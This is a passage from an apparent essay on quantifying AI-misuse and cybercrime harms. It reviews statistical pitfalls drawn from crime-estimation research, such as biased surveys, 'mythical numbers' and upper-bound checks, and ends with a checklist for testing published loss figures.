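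SaferAI's hacking model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* draws its samples from a Bayesian network, a map of which quantities depend on which others. This lets the value drawn for one input affect the next. Modelers still have to estimate how strong each dependence is, and they have hardly any data for open-weight misuse.

### When agreement between methods means something

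Two estimates of the same quantity can be better than one. The usual way to combine them gives more weight to the more precise one. With estimates x₁ and x₂ and standard errors σ₁ and σ₂:

Combined estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If a survey puts N at 60,000 with a standard error of 20,000, and overlapping records put it at 90,000 with a standard error of 10,000, the second estimate gets four times the weight. The combined estimate is 84,000, with a standard error of about 8,900.

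This formula works only if the errors are independent and neither method is biased. If both methods miss everyone who runs a model privately, it still gives 84,000 with a misleadingly small estimated error. Similarly, the two groups of Cambridge decoys produced similar results even though both missed most attacks.

Florêncio and Herley's *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* describes this problem in surveys of sexual behaviour. In country after country, men report between three and nine times as many female partners as women report male partners, although the averages must be the same in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women. Most of the discrepancy comes from a few men who claim very large numbers. A researcher who had surveyed only men, in five countries, would have found five results that broadly agreed, and could not have detected the error without the women's answers.

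Agreement between estimates is more convincing when their methods would fail in different ways. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2012 study by Anderson, Barton and colleagues for Britain's Ministry of Defence, estimated how many British homes had a computer in a botnet, a network of infected machines that criminals control. Microsoft's clean-up software had removed about 500,000 such infections in the first half of 2010, which suggested just over a million for the year. A Dutch study that worked with internet providers suggested that about 6 per cent of Britain's 19 million broadband customers, or 1.1 million, had been infected. One figure came from software on the machines and the other from measurements across providers' networks, so a mistake in one was unlikely to be repeated in the other. Both could still have missed infections that nobody yet knew how to detect.

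Counting internet addresses had produced much less accurate figures, because one infected computer can appear under many addresses. When Dutch police took down the Bredolab botnet, the claimed total was 30 million machines, but the true number was probably 3 million. Analysts who all counted addresses could have agreed on 30 million, so their agreement would not have shown that the figure was right.

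One method can also cover what another misses. Reason describes how Beau Kilmer and colleagues at the RAND Corporation estimated the number of American heroin users. The national household survey misses users who live outside ordinary households, refuse to take part or lie about their drug use. RAND therefore relied mainly on interviews and urine tests of people under arrest, then added estimates for women, teenagers and men whom the police had not arrested. The result was far higher than the household survey's. For open-weight models, the equivalent would be a source that reaches private users, such as devices that police seized for unrelated reasons.

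### Drug and money-laundering totals

Crime statistics include some famous totals that nobody could justify. In 1998 the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) gave a "consensus range" for money laundering of 2 to 5 per cent of world economic output. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Expert Panel on Emerging Crimes*, the economist Francisco Thoumi later spent two days at IMF headquarters looking for someone who could explain the figure and found no real basis for it. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against laundering, tried from 1996 to 2000 to produce a documented estimate and failed.

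Levi and Reuter (2006), in *Money Laundering*, call such numbers "facts by repetition". El Khoury (2026) still repeats the 2 to 5 per cent figure in *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, a book review in the IMF's own magazine, and treats the scale of laundering as broadly unchanged despite decades of controls. But applying a fixed percentage to a growing economy gives a larger sum every year without any new measurement, so the figure cannot show whether the controls worked.

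The error in drug totals was easier to identify. The United Nations put world trade in illegal drugs at about $400 billion a year. Reuter and Greenfield (2001), in *Measuring Global Drug Markets*, found that this figure came from multiplying the quantity consumed worldwide by something close to American prices, though about three-quarters of heroin was consumed in poorer Asian countries, where it cost much less. Most of the value is also added after the drugs enter the consuming country. The total was about $20 billion to $25 billion when counted the same way as other traded goods.

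Even carefully built estimates need wide ranges. Levi and Reuter suggest treating the American government's estimate of $70 billion in drug sales in 2000 as a range of $35 billion to $105 billion. They warn that a 10 per cent rise in such an estimate over a year is as likely to reflect a change in method or coverage as a change in crime.

Reuter (1984), in *(Continued) Vitality of Mythical Numbers*, found that bad figures on heroin addiction lasted because many people had an interest in keeping them high and almost no one had an interest in keeping them accurate. The exact figures also made little difference to policy, so few people had a reason to check them. Companies on both sides of the dispute over open-weight models also gain from figures that favor their position, and neither side benefits from a range wide enough to reflect the uncertainty.

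### Surveys that rest on a few answers

Surveys of losses can go wrong even when the sample is representative. If 1,000 people stand for a population of 200 million, each dollar a respondent reports adds $200,000 to the national estimate. Florêncio and Herley point out that one person who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion.

In its 2006 survey of identity theft, the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two answers as irrelevant or inconsistent. Including them would have added $37.3 billion and tripled the estimate. The Commission's published totals were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008, so either identity theft fell sharply and then rose again, or the estimates were mostly noise.

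These mistakes do not cancel out. A victim who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but overstate it by any amount. The problem is worse for rare crimes because few respondents have anything to report. One survey of 4,000 people included only about three phishing victims. If a crime affects 1 per cent of people and another 1 per cent make up an experience of it, half the reports are false.

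Florêncio and Herley conclude that no one can have any faith in the cybercrime loss surveys of the time. Their criticism applies less to counts of incidents. In a crime survey where each respondent represents 1,600 people, one invented fraud adds only 1,600 to a total of several million. N, the number of incidents, is therefore usually more reliable than h, the average harm, when h means money lost.

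They recommend comparing the average loss with the median, which is the middle value when losses are ranked by size. An average far above the median means that a few people account for much of the total. Losses in the FBI's AI-labelled complaints for 2025 average about $40,000, but that figure does not show whether the typical victim lost $40,000 or $400.

### How Anderson and colleagues handled the cost of cybercrime

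In 2011 a report by the defence company Detica put the annual cost of cybercrime to Britain at £27 billion. It said companies lost £21 billion of this, mainly through espionage and the theft of business secrets. Experts and the press widely disbelieved the report, and the Ministry of Defence asked Anderson and colleagues to work out what was known about the cost.

"Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime" separates criminals' revenue, victims' direct losses, indirect losses such as reduced trust in online banking, and the cost of defences. The value of h can vary greatly depending on which of these it includes. For example, a single botnet sent about a third of all spam in 2010 and made roughly $2.7 million for the criminals who ran it, but the cost of preventing spam worldwide was probably more than $1 billion.

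Anderson and colleagues' table of costs distinguishes figures they estimated directly from figures they scaled up or down using Britain's 5 per cent share of the world economy. It also marks entries that are probably too low or highly uncertain. The table has no grand total because they thought one would be "entirely misleading", since people would quote it without the warnings and the roughest entries would outweigh the best ones.

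They still recommended spending less on antivirus software and other precautions and more on catching criminals. Clayton (2020), one of the researchers, summarised the costs per person as hundreds of dollars for tax and benefit fraud, tens of dollars for fraud that had moved online, and about ten cents for new kinds of cybercrime, against roughly $100 for defence. These gaps are so large that a twofold error hardly matters. But spammers earned little partly because filters blocked their messages, so low losses do not prove that the filters were a waste of money. Proving that would require an estimate of the losses without them.

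The researchers repeated the exercise seven years later, and their main conclusions had barely changed. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) reports that about half of all property crime was by then online. The researchers had only guessed this in 2012, but several victim surveys had since confirmed it. Payment fraud had doubled but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments, according to *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), their own account on Light Blue Touchpaper.

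### Whether a total is worth estimating

Some criminologists think researchers should stop trying to estimate some totals. Ferwerda (2023), in *Are Dark Number Estimates of Crime Feasible and Useful?*, quotes Reuter's view that knowing how much money criminals launder "serves no important policy purpose". Money-laundering controls are meant to reduce drug dealing, corruption and terrorism, and an agency judged on the volume of laundering might pursue easy cases that do little to reduce them. Reuter also sees no method that could produce a credible figure. Others add that public research money would do more good elsewhere.

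Ferwerda accepts that current estimates of money laundering give little more than the order of magnitude, and that they can't show whether a policy worked. But he argues that governments need some idea of a problem's size to set priorities, and that methods improve through failed attempts. For example, work on measuring unemployment began in 1880 but took until the late 1930s to produce widely accepted techniques.

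The comparison with unemployment is encouraging but limited, because most unemployed people have no reason to hide from a survey. The better reply to Reuter is that a decision may not need a good estimate, since an upper or lower bound can be enough.

*The Vitality of Mythical Numbers* (Singer 1971, reprinted in Tufte 2006) is the classic example of checking an estimate against an upper limit. Officials and researchers commonly said that heroin addicts in New York City stole $2 billion to $5 billion of property a year. They multiplied 100,000 addicts by a $30 daily habit, then by about four, because dealers in stolen goods pay only a quarter of the value. Singer instead estimated how much all thieves stole. He allowed $150 million for shoplifting, which was 1 per cent of the city's retail sales, $100 million for 500,000 burglaries, and $80 million for robbing 800,000 people of $100 each.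 Addicts could not have stolen more than all thieves together, so even with generous allowances for other crimes, he could find no basis for a figure above $500 million. Even if each of his inputs had been wrong by a factor of two, the total would still have been below $2 billion.

The wide range in the worked example can settle some decisions in the same way. Suppose a proposed restriction would prevent half the marginal harm, or between 400 and 48,000 units. Without further research, the government should reject the restriction if the lost benefits are equivalent to 60,000 units and adopt it if they are equivalent to 300. If they are equivalent to 10,000, the range does not settle the decision, because the restriction is worthwhile only if marginal harm exceeds 20,000. The simulation with independent inputs puts the chance of that at about one in three. A better count of N could change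 the decision in this case, so it would be worth paying for.

### Checks on a published figure

Suppose a news story reports that open-weight AI models cost Americans $5 billion in fraud last year. A reader can test the claim without special data.

1. **Trace it to a calculation.** If every source cites another source, or an expert who gave no method, the figure is a guess.
2. **Find out what was counted.** Losses in complaints that mention AI, losses in frauds that used an open-weight model, and losses those models added are three different amounts.
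3. **Ask what would have happened anyway.** If victims would have lost 90 per cent of the $5 billion anyway, the releases added $500 million.
4. **Work out how many answers support it.** If 2,000 respondents represent 260 million adults, each reported dollar counts 130,000 times. Claimed losses of about $38,000 are then enough to produce $5 billion, and one person could have reported them all.
5. **Compare it with something that must be larger.** Victims reported $20.9 billion of losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2025. Unreported losses could make room for the $5 billion, but it would equal almost a quarter of everything reported, so the story should explain how that is possible.
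6. **Look for people who could not appear in the data.** AI companies' records, for instance, leave out anyone who ran a model privately.
7. **Read what the margin of error covers.** It often includes only the luck of the sample and leaves out a guessed tool share or substitution rate.
8. **Check any trend against changes in recording.** A new tick-box, a new reporting law or a growing number of transactions can raise a total when the risk to each person has not changed.
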